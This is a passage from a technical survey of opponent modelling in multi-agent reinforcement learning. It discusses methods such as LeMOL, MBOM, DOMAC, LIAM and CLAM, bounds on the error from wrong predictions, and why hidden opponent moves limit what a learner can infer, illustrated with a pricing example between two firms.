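The experiment is a narrow test because it used only one game and one kind of opponent. The attacker used the same algorithm and settings throughout, so the earlier runs were a good guide to the later ones. In principle LeMOL does not need to know how its opponent learns, but a predictor trained on MADDPG attackers might misjudge one that learns differently. Most rivals also learn only once, so the predictor could not be trained on repeated runs of their learning. A firm could train it on simulated competitors instead, but its accuracy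 would then depend on how closely they resembled the real one. Only the defender's training was decentralised, since MADDPG let the attacker query the defender's policy.

### What a prediction adds to the agent's own history

An agent can compute a prediction $g(h_i)$ from its own history $h_i$ and use both to choose its action, so that its policy is $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, g(h_i))$. Because $h_i$ determines $g(h_i)$, another policy that takes only $h_i$ as input could behave identically. A prediction therefore cannot raise the best return achievable with the full history. For example, if firm 1 forecasts the rival's price from a list of past prices, the forecast adds no information to the list.

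LeMOL's predictor learned from earlier runs, so it has information from outside the current run. But that benefit comes from the additional experience, which a policy trained on the same runs could also use.

In practice, an agent's policy seldom has the full history. LeMOL's policy network receives the latest observation and the prediction, which reflects earlier observations and episodes. The prediction therefore gives the policy a form of memory, which the MADDPG defender lacked. Part of LeMOL's advantage over MADDPG in the centralised comparison may come from this memory rather than from predicting actions as such.

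A predictor also lets firm 1 make better use of old data. Suppose the rival changed its pricing 30 days ago and firm 1's buffer contains records of 1,000 older days. The predictor can learn the rival's new rule from the 30 recent days, and firm 1 can then apply it to the older ones, so the targets for those days reflect what the rival would do now. Without a predictor, firm 1 would have to wait until enough new records had replaced the old ones. Firm 1 could also use LeMOL's descriptions of the rival at different times to get the old and new action probabilities for reweighting old records, though Davies and colleagues do not use them that way.

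Finally, learning to predict an opponent's actions can help train a network, because those actions give it something to learn from at every step, even when rewards are rare. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained teams to predict their teammates' movements and future rewards, using the same internal memory that the policy relied on. The agents did not need these predictions after training, yet the prediction task improved performance by an average of 16% in predator-prey and football games. This setting is very different from one with hidden policies, since the teammates shared one network and exchanged messages, and a central controller supplied the correct answers during training.

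Predicting other agents does not always help. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), agents that had to predict other players' positions and inventories did worse in almost every case. In one example, though, the agent correctly expected another player's relative position to shift when it moved, so an agent can evidently learn something true about others that does not improve its policy.

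*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) tests whether the benefit comes from training or from the predictions themselves. Two agents compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid, and each sees only its surroundings. The learner predicts which food its opponent is heading for and receives the prediction as a map. After training, Petran and Edelkamp replaced this map with zeros and let the learner keep playing.

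On a map with scattered food, poor visibility and stable training, the agent trained with predictions collected 3.33 items when it had them during play and 2.23 when it didn't. A baseline agent trained without predictions collected 2.69, so the first agent had come to rely on its predictions during play. On a denser map, where ordinary training was unstable, the agent collected 2.18 items with predictions and 2.13 without them. It still beat the baseline by about half an item, so the predictor had mainly helped during training.

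As in LeMOL's experiment, memory alone might explain some of the gain, because the predictor receives up to 50 past observations and the baseline's network does not. Setting the map to zero also gives the network an input it never saw in training, which can itself reduce performance. Each setting had only three training runs on the first map and six on the second.

When training was stable, the advantage disappeared against an opponent that raced to the food nearest the learner. The difference was 0.12 items with poor visibility and 0.02 with good visibility. Petran and Edelkamp explain that such an opponent's intentions depend on the learner, which already knows where it is going.

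An opponent's next action may not be the best thing to predict either. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti et al., 2026) contrasts Rock-Paper-Scissors, where only the opponent's next move matters, with chess, where a player has to think about later positions. Its method trains separate predictors for the opponents' actions, the opponents' observations, future states and the learner's future rewards, and the policy learns how much weight to give each. In foraging, pursuit, poker and football games, this mixture matched or beat the comparison methods. The opponents kept fixed policies, so the results do not show which prediction works best against opponents that are also learning.

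### How much a wrong prediction matters

How accurate does a prediction have to be? Let $p(a)$ be the true probability that the opponent takes action $a$ in a given situation, $\hat{p}(a)$ the predicted probability, and $Q(a)$ the value to the learner, with the learner's own action held fixed. Then

$$\left|\sum_a p(a)\,Q(a) - \sum_a \hat{p}(a)\,Q(a)\right| \le \left(\max_a Q(a) - \min_a Q(a)\right) \mathrm{TV}(p, \hat{p}),$$

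$$\mathrm{TV}(p, \hat{p}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - \hat{p}(a)|.$$

The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the amount of probability that has to move between actions to turn $\hat{p}$ into $p$. Moving probability from one action to another changes the average value by the amount moved times the difference between the two actions' values. This difference cannot exceed the range of $Q$, which gives the bound.

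In the MADDPG example, the next day was worth 100 or 80 to firm 1, depending on the rival's price, and firm 1 gave the rival's true choice a probability of 80%. The distance between the predicted and true policies is 0.2 and the range of values is 20, so the error in the next day's value is at most 4. After discounting by 0.95, the error in the target is at most 3.8. This equals the actual error in that example (89.8 instead of 86) because the rival has only two actions.

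The error depends on the range as well as the distance, so a high average accuracy can be misleading if the few wrong predictions occur where the range is large.

The bound covers a single prediction with a correct $Q$. A critic learns from its own estimates, so errors can accumulate. Suppose the range is never more than $R$ and the distance never more than $\varepsilon$, and let $E$ be the largest error in the critic's values. Each target contains an error of up to $\gamma R \varepsilon$ from the prediction, plus up to $\gamma E$ from the critic's estimate of the next value. Hence

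$$E \le \gamma R \varepsilon + \gamma E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E \le \frac{\gamma R \varepsilon}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With $R = 20$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the limit is 76. The predictor would have to be wrong by the full amount, in the same direction, at every step to produce an error this large.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, derive a related bound for agents that train on simulated play. Their agents see the state and the others' past actions but do not know the others' policies. Each agent learns a model of the environment and of every opponent, and uses them to simulate $k$ steps from a real situation. The gap between simulated and real returns is at most

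$$2 r_{\max}\left[k\,\varepsilon_m + (k+1)\sum_j \varepsilon_j + \text{a term for policy changes}\right].$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\varepsilon_m$ is the error of the environment model, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the total variation error of the model of opponent $j$. The last term reflects how much the policies have changed since the agent collected its data. It shrinks as $k$ grows, so a longer simulation depends less on outdated behaviour, though it depends more on the models.

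Zhang and colleagues use more accurate opponent models for more steps of a simulation. If the best model has an error of 0.05 and another has an error of 0.2, an eight-step simulation uses the better model for all eight steps and the other for only two. For the remaining six steps, the learner sends the simulated state to the real opponent and asks what it would do. A teammate could answer, but a rival with a private policy would not, so the learner could only shorten the simulation or accept the model's error.

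### The likeliest action can give the wrong answer

LeMOL reduces each prediction to the likeliest action, which can cause a serious error even when the predicted probabilities are perfect. Suppose an opponent plays H 60% of the time and T 40% of the time. One of the learner's options pays $+1$ against H and $-3$ against T, and the other always pays 0. The first option is worth

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-3) = -0.6,$$

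so the learner should choose the second. If it considers only the likeliest action, H, the first option appears to be worth $+1$, and it loses an average of 0.6 per round. The bound gives the same error: the distance between the true probabilities and a certain H is 0.4 and the range is 4, which makes 1.6. A learner that knew nothing about the opponent and assumed 50:50 would estimate $-1$ and choose correctly. More data cannot fix the mistake, because the predictor is already right that H is more likely.

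The payoffs determine whether the shortcut changes the decision. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, use a hide-and-seek game in which the seeker gets $+1$ if the two players' actions match and $-1$ if they do not. As they point out, every forecast on the same side of 50% has the same best response, so the seeker only needs to know which action is more likely. In the H and T example, the first option only becomes worthwhile once the opponent plays H more than 75% of the time, so forecasts of 60% and 90% lead to different choices even though H is the more likely action in both. Even in hide-and-seek, a critic that used only the most likely action would overestimate the value of a good choice. Matching an action with a 60% probability is worth 0.2, but the critic would value it at 1.

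An opponent can be hard to predict even if it doesn't choose at random. In Keep-Away, an attacker might always run straight to the goal, but a defender that doesn't know which landmark is the goal can't be sure which way the attacker will go. At the start, the right prediction might be 50% for each landmark, and a defender that commits to one leaves the other open.

The remedy is to average over all the opponent's actions. *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (2019) describes an agent that computes

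$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \int \rho(a_{-i} \mid s, a_i)\, Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})\, da_{-i}.$$

However, the average is only as accurate as $\rho$. In cooperative games, this agent assumes others will act in its interest, so it could mispredict a partner with different aims.

Feeding the predicted probabilities into the critic, as MADDPG does with its approximate policies, can give wrong values. A critic that has learned the values of H and T separately may output any value for a 60:40 mixture, unless its output is linear between them. The learner can avoid this by evaluating each action separately and averaging the results, weighted by the predicted probabilities. With many opponents, there are too many joint actions to average over, but the learner can sample actions from the predicted distribution instead, which is noisier but correct on average.

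### Opponents that keep learning

A predictor trained on past actions tends to lag behind an opponent that learns. Suppose firm 1 predicts the chance of a high price from how often its rival priced high over the last 100 days, and 50 days ago the rival switched from pricing high 90% of the time to 20%. Firm 1 then predicts 55% instead of 20%. If the rival's high and low prices correspond to values of 100 and 80, firm 1's estimate of the expected value is off by $0.35 \times 20 = 7$. A shorter window would catch up faster but give noisier predictions.

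In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested a method for predicting an opponent's actions when its policy is hidden. The method, MBOM, starts with an ordinary action predictor and fine-tunes it on the opponent's latest actions. It then uses a learned model of the environment to work out how the opponent could best respond to the agent, and trains a second predictor on those responses. A third predictor can model an opponent that anticipates the agent's reply, and so on. MBOM weights the predictors by how well they predicted the opponent's recent actions. For example, if two equally weighted predictors assigned probabilities of 90% and 30% to the opponent's latest action, their new weights are 0.75 and 0.25 before smoothing.

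Yu and colleagues compared MBOM with PPO, which has no opponent model, and with Meta-MAPG, which trains an agent to adapt quickly and to account for its influence on the opponent's learning. Some opponents were fixed, some learned with PPO during play, and others learned while also predicting the agent's actions.

| | Fixed opponent | Learning opponent | Learning and predicting opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
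| **Triangle Game, average score** | | | |
| PPO | −13.29 | −18.42 | −20.51 |
| Meta-MAPG | −2.01 | −5.76 | −6.14 |
| MBOM | −1.19 | −1.66 | −2.75 |
| **Goalkeeper against shooter, % won** | | | |
| PPO | 40.6 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
| Meta-MAPG | 44.4 | 36.6 | 31.1 |
| MBOM | 59.5 | 51.3 | 64.2 |

A version of MBOM that keeps only the ordinary action predictor did about as well as full MBOM against fixed opponents but worse against those that learned. Predicting actions from past behaviour was therefore enough only when the opponent's behaviour stayed the same. To handle changing opponents, LeMOL learns from earlier runs how they change, while MBOM assumes that they will move towards a better response. MBOM also requires the opponent's rewards. In a game with opposed or shared rewards, the learner can work these out from its own. In other games, Yu and colleagues assume that the learner can see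 the opponent's rewards while it collects its initial data.

Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek study from October 2026 uses language models as players and measures prediction and success separately. Both players see all past actions and neither has private observations, so the opponent's policy is the only thing hidden. The main opponents are programs that update their model of the player after every round. The simplest estimates how often the player picks each action, while others also model how the player learns.

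Fine-tuning on good moves raised the payoffs of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, against one of the more sophisticated opponents. In one version, the model also had to state its view of the opponent before moving. Its payoffs improved in both roles, but its forecasts were worse than a constant forecast of 50%, with a mean squared error of 0.131 compared with 0.052. Better results against an opponent are therefore not evidence of better predictions.

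Training directly on the opponent's action probabilities reduced the error on new matches from 0.081 to 0.010 when the model was given the opponent's type and settings. In a later set of matches, withholding these details raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Xie and colleagues then ran a further round of training with the details left out of half the examples. With the details withheld, the error was about a third lower than after the same amount of training with full details, though it was higher against the simplest opponent.

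OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a similar difficulty. When given the opponent's rules for updating its beliefs, it calculated the probability of the next action to within 0.001 in 96.3% of cases. In a separate test without the rules, it chose the best action in 66.7% of cases when it had to estimate the opponent's belief itself, and in 96.3% when it was given the true belief. These tests used only 54 decisions from six matches, but they suggest that the model had trouble inferring a hidden rule from visible actions, since it could apply a rule or a belief once it had one.

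But access to an opponent's policy does not always lead to a better outcome. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but either can gain by defecting alone. The agents played half their games against other learners and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. They saw the moves but did not know who they were playing.

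One type of agent learned to predict actions, observations and rewards, and chose its moves by simulating how the game might continue. The other type used the actor-critic method A2C and had a memory of the game, but made no explicit predictions. Both learned to cooperate, as one would expect if an agent with a full history does not need a predictor.

Weis and colleagues then gave the agents the parameters of each fixed strategy at the start of the game, and a label when the opponent was another learner. These agents ended up defecting against each other. Weis and colleagues argue that an agent that works out its opponent's strategy during a game also changes its behaviour in response, so the opponent can steer it towards cooperation. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more. Agents that knew from the start whom they were facing did not need to adapt during the game,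 and lost the responsiveness that had made cooperation possible.

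## Opponent models trained without any record of the opponent's actions

LeMOL and MBOM learn to predict an opponent from its visible actions. If the two firms quote their prices privately, firm 1 has no record of its rival's prices (level 4 on the four-level scale) and cannot check its guesses against them, but it still knows its own profits. In *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022) use the agent's own rewards to train an opponent model. They reason that better guesses about an opponent lead to better decisions, so a higher reward is indirect evidence that the guesses have improved.

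### From a guess to an action and back

Their algorithm, DOMAC, controls a team whose members share observations and actions during training. It receives nothing from the opponents.

1. Agent $i$ has one network for each opponent $k$. The network takes the agent's own observation $o_i$ and gives a probability $\mu_k(\hat{a}_k \mid o_i)$ for each action the opponent might take.
2. The agent's policy $\pi$ takes the observation and one combination $\hat{a}$ of guessed actions, and gives probabilities for the agent's own actions.
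3. The agent averages these probabilities over the possible guesses and draws its action from the result:

$$\rho(a_i \mid o_i) = \sum_{\hat{a}} \pi(a_i \mid \hat{a}, o_i) \prod_k \mu_k(\hat{a}_k \mid o_i).$$

4. A critic estimates the return, and the policy gradient adjusts both $\pi$ and the opponent models.

DOMAC averages over the opponents' possible actions, which avoids LeMOL's mistake of considering only the most likely one. Three opponents with six actions each already have 216 possible combinations of actions, so DOMAC averages over a sample of them, 80 in this case.

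Leaving out a bonus for exploration, the gradient for the parameters $\psi_k$ of one opponent model is

$$\nabla_{\psi_k} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\bar{Z}\; \nabla_{\psi_k} \log \rho(a_i \mid o_i)\,\right],$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the critic's estimate of the average return. No opponent action appears in it. When an action turns out well, the update raises the probability of the guesses that would have led the policy to choose that action.

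Suppose firm 1's rival prices high on ordinary days and low on market days. Firm 1 knows what day it is but never learns the rival's price. On an ordinary day, its model guesses "high" with probability $q$. Its policy prices high with probability 0.9 after the guess "high" and 0.2 after the guess "low", so

$$\rho(\text{high}) = 0.9q + 0.2(1 - q) = 0.2 + 0.7q.$$

Because the rival prices high, firm 1 earns 10 if it prices high and 8 if it prices low. Raising $q$ by 0.1 therefore raises the expected profit by $0.07 \times 2 = 0.14$. The gradient moves the guess towards the truth without any record of the rival's price.

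The critic takes the team's observations and actions and outputs $K$ numbers, usually five, that approximate the distribution of possible returns. Its targets are the reward plus the discounted value of each number at the next step. The training loss penalises overestimates and underestimates in a different ratio for each output, so the outputs settle at different points of the distribution.

Sun and colleagues argue that this more detailed assessment guides the opponent models better, but only the average of the five numbers enters the gradient. A return that is always 6 has the same effect on the opponent model as one that is 0 in two games out of five and 10 in the rest. Any benefit must therefore come from a more accurate average or from easier training of the critic. The printed formula also gets the average wrong, because it places the outputs at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the distribution.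 For returns spread evenly between 0 and 10, it gives 6 instead of 5.

### Results in eight games

Sun and colleagues tested DOMAC in two predator-prey games, two versions of the bomb-laying game Pommerman and four StarCraft battles. The opponents kept fixed policies. The main baseline, MAAC, is a version of MADDPG for discrete actions. OMAC adds only the opponent models to MAAC, and DMAC adds only the new critic. Another variant used the opponents' real policies during training instead of the opponent models' predictions.

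The paper compares final performance in curves, in which DOMAC beats the baselines and comes close to the variant with the real policies. It gives figures for learning speed, measured as the percentage of the training budget that each method needed to match MAAC's best result:

| Game | MAAC | OMAC | DMAC | MAPPO | DOMAC | Real policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 predators, 1 prey | 77.4 | 45.2 | 36.7 | 35.3 | 31.1 | 29.9 |
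| 5 predators, 2 prey | 77.1 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 39.5 | 30.2 | 16.9 |
| Pommerman, free-for-all | 76.4 | 52.4 | 48.1 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 35.8 |
| Pommerman, teams | 59.1 | 42.6 | 38.5 | 37.9 | 34.5 | 32.1 |
| StarCraft, 5m_vs_6m | 72.0 | 66.3 | 56.3 | 47.3 | 29.3 | 27.6 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 82.7 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 35.3 | 31.6 | 28.4 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 88 | 55 | 82 | 53 | 51.5 | 39.4 |
| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | 90 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 75.2 | 70.1 | 46.7 |

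DOMAC learned fastest in every game among the methods without access to the opponents' policies. The opponent models account for the gap between DMAC and DOMAC, which ranges from 4 percentage points in team Pommerman to 30.5 in MMM2, the hardest battle, where DOMAC won 60.1% of games after training. Access to the real policies still shortened training considerably in the larger predator-prey game and in 1c3s5z.

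The opponent models barely enlarge the network. In team Pommerman, DOMAC has 8.10 million parameters and MAAC has 8.08 million, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain the models' benefit. The models compute their predictions from the agent's own record, so a policy without them could behave identically. They must therefore help by making a good policy easier to learn.

### Two guesses with the same reward

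Sun and colleagues tested the models' predictions by comparing them with the opponents' true policies, which they used only for this check. In the larger predator-prey game, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two fell during training, and faster with the distributional critic. The models also became more confident. The paper plots these measures without stating values, so it is hard to judge how accurate the predictions were.

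The pricing example shows why high rewards do not establish accuracy. Suppose ordinary days and market days are equally common, and compare three versions of firm 1:

| Guess on ordinary days | Guess on market days | What the policy does | Correct guesses | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Sets the guessed price | 100% | 7.5 |
| Low | High | Sets the opposite price | 0% | 7.5 |
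| High | High | Ignores the guess and uses the day | 50% | 7.5 |

All three price high on ordinary days, earning 10, and low on market days, earning 5. The second model contains as much information as the first, but with the labels swapped, and the third contains no information.

Training on reward does not favour the correct labels over reversed ones. If firm 1's policy had started with the probabilities reversed, pricing high with probability 0.2 after the guess "high" and 0.9 after "low", raising $q$ by 0.1 would have lowered the expected profit by 0.14. The gradient would then have pushed the model towards the wrong guess, and the policy would have learned to treat each guess as if it meant the opposite.

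If the network treats the possible guesses as interchangeable inputs and starts from random weights, every assignment of labels is equally likely. Averaged over many runs, such a model's divergence from the true policy cannot be lower than that of an even guess. Suppose the rival is certain to price high and a model gives one of the two prices a probability of 90%. The divergence is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$ with the right labels and $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$ with the wrong ones, which averages 1.20. Giving each price a probability of 50% results in a divergence of $\ln 2 = 0.69$. Reward alone therefore does not explain the agreement that Sun and colleagues measured. The agreement might come from the way their program represents actions, or from chance, but they do not discuss what determines the labels.

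The results of two of their other tests also have a second possible explanation. In the first, they changed the number of outputs of each opponent model from 5 to 3, 8 or 16, and the version with 5 learned best. Opponents and controlled agents both have five actions, so the outputs could represent the agent's own plans just as well as predictions of the opponents' actions. In the second, they hid the opponents from the agents' observations, and performance fell. The policy uses the same observations, so it would have performed worse even if the opponent models had learned nothing.

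A fairer test would freeze the model and train a separate predictor to infer the opponent's actions from the model's outputs. This would detect useful information however the model labels it. The test would also need to compare this predictor with one that receives only the agent's observation, since the observation alone may reveal the action.

### Errors that cannot affect the reward

Mistaking one opponent strategy for another does the learner no harm if the two are observationally equivalent. Nguyen, Seo and Wang (*Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, 2026) use this term for two strategies that give the same probability of every observation, however the learner plays. The observations include the learner's own payoff, so any given learner strategy earns the same expected payoff against both, and both have the same best responses.

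For example, suppose a rival is overstocked on a random half of days, and firm 1 sees neither the rival's stock nor its price. The rival could price low when overstocked and high otherwise, or do the reverse. Under either strategy, firm 1 faces a low rival price half the time and earns an average of 6 by pricing high and 6.5 by pricing low. Firm 1 could not learn which strategy the rival uses from any amount of data, and it would gain nothing from knowing.

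Firm 1 could detect that the model's labels are reversed if it knew the rules of the game, as the learners of Nguyen and colleagues do. A profit of 10 is possible only if both firms price high, so a firm that knows its profit table can infer the rival's price from its own records. DOMAC has no such table, and a learner cannot always work out the rules from its own records, as a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with hidden moves shows.

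Partial observations can be enough to play well against a fixed opponent when the rules are known. Nguyen and colleagues tested two estimation methods in a small poker game and a negotiation game. They measured regret against the best response, scaled so that a learner expecting random play scores 1. The first method models the opponent as a mixture of strategies from a library. When such a mixture could represent the opponent, the score fell below 0.01 once the number of observed games equalled the number of situations in which the opponent might have to act. Against other opponents, this method did no better than expecting random play. The second method uses no library and scored between 0.021 and 0.058 against those opponents, but after 100 times as many games.

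Correct labels matter when an agent uses its guesses for a second purpose. If a merger changed firm 1's profits, firm 1 could combine the correct model with the new profit table straight away, but with the reversed model it would choose the wrong price until its policy had learned again. Similarly, a learner could not safely use DOMAC's guesses in place of the missing next action in MADDPG's target, because each action has a fixed meaning in MADDPG's critic.

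### LIAM: other agents' records in training only

A designer can obtain the labels by recording the other agents during training, even if the trained agent must act without those records. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) proposes a method called LIAM that does this. LIAM needs level 2 access in training and level 4 in use.

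LIAM has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a recurrent network that condenses the agent's own observations and past actions into a summary $z_t$. From this summary alone, the decoder has to reconstruct what the other agents are observing and doing at that moment. With $o_t^{-1}$ and $a_t^{-1}$ for their observations and actions, the loss over $H$ steps is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left[\left(f^{o}(z_t) - o_t^{-1}\right)^2 - \log f^{\pi}(a_t^{-1} \mid z_t)\right].$$

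The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed observation, and the second trains the action prediction the way MADDPG trains its approximate policies. The actor and critic receive $z_t$ together with the agent's latest observation, but their gradients do not change the encoder, so only the reconstruction task shapes LIAM's opponent model, whereas in DOMAC the reward does. After training, the designer can discard the decoder.

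Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three games. In each game, the other agents' behaviour was chosen at random every episode from ten fixed policies. Two comparison agents mark the lower and upper ends of the range of possible results. The first has a recurrent network but no agent model, and the second receives the other agents' observations and actions even during play. In all three games, LIAM's returns were closer to the second agent's than to the first's.

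In one of the games, two agents each have to reach the landmark that matches their own colour, but only the other agent can see that colour. After ten steps, the LIAM agent identified both the other agent's action and its own colour more than 90% of the time. In one episode, the agent was red but at first misidentified its colour as blue and headed for the blue landmark. It kept sending messages, observed how the other agent reacted and corrected its course. Accuracy was lower in the other two games, where the other agents were often out of sight.

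A version of LIAM whose decoder reconstructed only the agent's own next observation and action had the lowest return of all the variants tested in the colour game. The other agents' records clearly helped there, even though the trained agent never received them. But LIAM can learn only about behaviour that affects the agent's own observations. Otherwise, the encoder would produce an average over all the policies it had encountered.

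### Learning from the agent's own record

Without those records, an agent can still learn from its own observations as well as from reward. *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Chang and colleagues, 2024) relies on the other agents keeping the same policy throughout an episode. Its method, CLAM, takes two excerpts from the agent's observations in one episode and blanks out some steps in one of them. It trains an encoder to give these two excerpts similar summaries, and to give excerpts from other episodes different ones. To do this, the encoder has to pick up something that persists within an episode, such as the other agents' style of play.

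The signal is imperfect. With ten policies to choose from, about one in ten of the "different" episodes involves the same policy, and the encoder may also pick up other things that stay constant, such as the agents' skill levels in a foraging game. Still, CLAM had the highest returns in all four test scenarios, at least 28% above plain PPO. It also beat LIAM, which was trained with the other agents' records, but CLAM uses a different kind of network, so this does not show that the records were useless.

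Ma and colleagues also ran the kind of test that DOMAC lacks. They froze the encoder and trained a separate network to predict the other agents' actions in a predator-prey game. The network was right more than 70% of the time after 30 steps when given the encoder's summary and the current observation, but its accuracy stayed below 50% when given the observation alone. The summary therefore contained information about the opponents' behaviour, even though the encoder was trained without their actions. Some of this information may be memory of earlier observations, which the comparison network did not have.

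An agent may not need a separate model of its partner. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents on task reward alone in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. Partners differed in how fast they could do each job, and the agent decided which job its partner should do. Linear predictors could estimate the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, and the estimates became more accurate as the episode went on.

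When the agent could not assign jobs, its memory contained much less of this information, even less than the memory of an agent trained with a single partner. This is to be expected of a summary trained on reward, since remembering a partner's speed does little to increase reward if the agent cannot act on it.

In a stricter test, the agents saw only their own square, their orientation and what they were holding. The skill of their unseen partners varied with how often those partners acted at random. Agents trained with many partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. These scores are evidence that memory and training with varied partners help. They don't establish Mon-Williams and colleagues' conclusion that the agents model their partners, because an agent could learn to wait longer when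 ingredients are late without representing its partner's next action.

### Which recent methods keep the restriction

Many methods that promise to work from local information keep to it only after training.

| Method | What training uses about the other agents | Restriction kept in training? |
|---|---|---|
| DOMAC (2022) | Nothing about opponents; teammates' observations and actions | Yes, for opponents |
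| CLAM (2024) | Nothing beyond the agent's own observations | Yes |
| Recurrent Overcooked agents (2025) | Nothing beyond the agent's own observations and the shared reward | Yes |
| RecBayes (2025) | A label for each known team and task | Yes, but it needs labels |
| *Think How Your Teammates Think* (2025) | Teammates' actual actions | No |
| Action inference for MADDPG (2026) | Every agent's true actions | No |
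| Food-target prediction (2026) | The opponent's true positions and rewards | No |

In *Think How Your Teammates Think* (2025), agents use local observations to model what their teammates perceive, believe and do, but learn by comparing predicted actions with actual ones. Walden and colleagues likewise train their action-inference network on recorded or simulated episodes. After each game, Petran and Edelkamp's program takes the place where the opponent next found food as the correct answer for the preceding steps. All three approaches suit a designer with a simulator better than they suit firm 1.

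RecBayes (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025), a method for joining an existing team, comes closer to firm 1's position. The agent first plays with each known team and stores its own observations and actions under that team's label. It learns a suitable policy for each team and trains a recurrent classifier to recognise the team from these records. When it later joins one of these teams without being told which, it mixes the stored policies according to the classifier's probabilities. Ribeiro and colleagues report that this works in grid games with up to about a million states.

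The labels give the classifier's outputs a fixed meaning, so RecBayes can predict a team's identity, but not its next action. It cannot identify a team it was not trained on. Labels can also be too coarse to help. Papoudakis and colleagues tried a similar classifier, which performed almost as well as LIAM in the colour game but could not distinguish the policies in the other two.

Some decentralised learners use the agent's own returns to detect when other agents have changed. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) describes one called RAC, which gives each policy a summary of its recent returns for this purpose. Similarly, a fall in firm 1's profits could alert it to a change in the rival's pricing, but weaker demand might cause the same fall.

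Giving an agent the other agent's actions does not guarantee that it will adapt either. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested transformers meant to adapt to a new teammate from the history of play, without further training. Giving them the teammate's true actions changed results in some kitchen layouts, but their performance over successive episodes followed much the same pattern as without them.

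## Rock-Paper-Scissors with hidden moves: what cannot be learned about the game

An agent can learn a world model, which predicts the observations and rewards that follow an action, and then practise in games simulated with that model. It then needs fewer real games, which helps when they are slow or expensive. MBOM, an opponent-modelling method that simulates the opponent's best responses, uses a world model but also has access to the opponent's actions. Holeček and Lisý argue that an agent cannot learn a correct model of the environment without observing those actions, which makes centralised training "a mathematical necessity".

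They test this on Rock-Paper-Scissors with one change: payoffs double whenever either player chooses Paper. (One appendix names Scissors instead, but that is the same game with the moves renamed.) The learner receives:

| | Opponent plays Rock | Opponent plays Paper | Opponent plays Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays Rock** | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| **Learner plays Paper** | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Learner plays Scissors** | −1 | 2 | 0 |

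A learner that sees both moves can fill in this table from nine rounds, one for each pair of moves. If both players choose at random, covering all nine pairs takes about 25 rounds on average. After that, the learner can train entirely on imagined rounds. A learner that sees only its own moves knows which row a reward belongs to, but not which column.

### Three obstacles

Holeček and Lisý begin with opponent moves that have the same effect. Suppose the learner only finds out whether it has won. If it plays Rock and doesn't win, the opponent may have played either Rock or Paper. This does not affect predictions about Rock, since the result is the same in both cases, but the learner cannot work out whether Paper would have won that round. Knowing the rules does not always help. In an example from *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013), agents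 know the game and use its outcomes as evidence of each other's hidden moves, but they learn very little when many different combinations of moves lead to the same bad state.

The second obstacle, which they call "policy-physics entanglement", is that the learner cannot separate the opponent's policy from the rules. Consider a game in which the opponent sees the learner's move before choosing its own. The learner receives 1 if the moves match and 0 otherwise, and the opponent copies its move 70% of the time. In a second game, the learner receives 1 at random 70% of the time, whatever the players do. A learner that never sees the opponent's moves gets the same kind of record in both games. In general, its records only determine the left-hand side of

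$$P(r \mid a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid a_1)\, P(r \mid a_1, a_2),$$

where $a_1$ is the learner's move, $a_2$ the opponent's move and $r$ the reward. Many combinations of an opponent policy $\pi_2$ and a set of rules $P(r \mid a_1, a_2)$ give the same total. More rounds against the same opponent cannot separate them. If the opponent starts copying only 20% of the time, however, the learner's average reward falls to 0.2 in the first game and stays at 0.7 in the second.

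In longer games, the confusion can extend to things the learner has not yet observed. Holeček and Lisý give the example of Battleship, where a model might predict the position of the enemy fleet from the learner's own layout because the two were correlated in past games. When a new opponent places its ships differently, the first unexpected hit or miss contradicts the prediction, and any plan based on it becomes useless.

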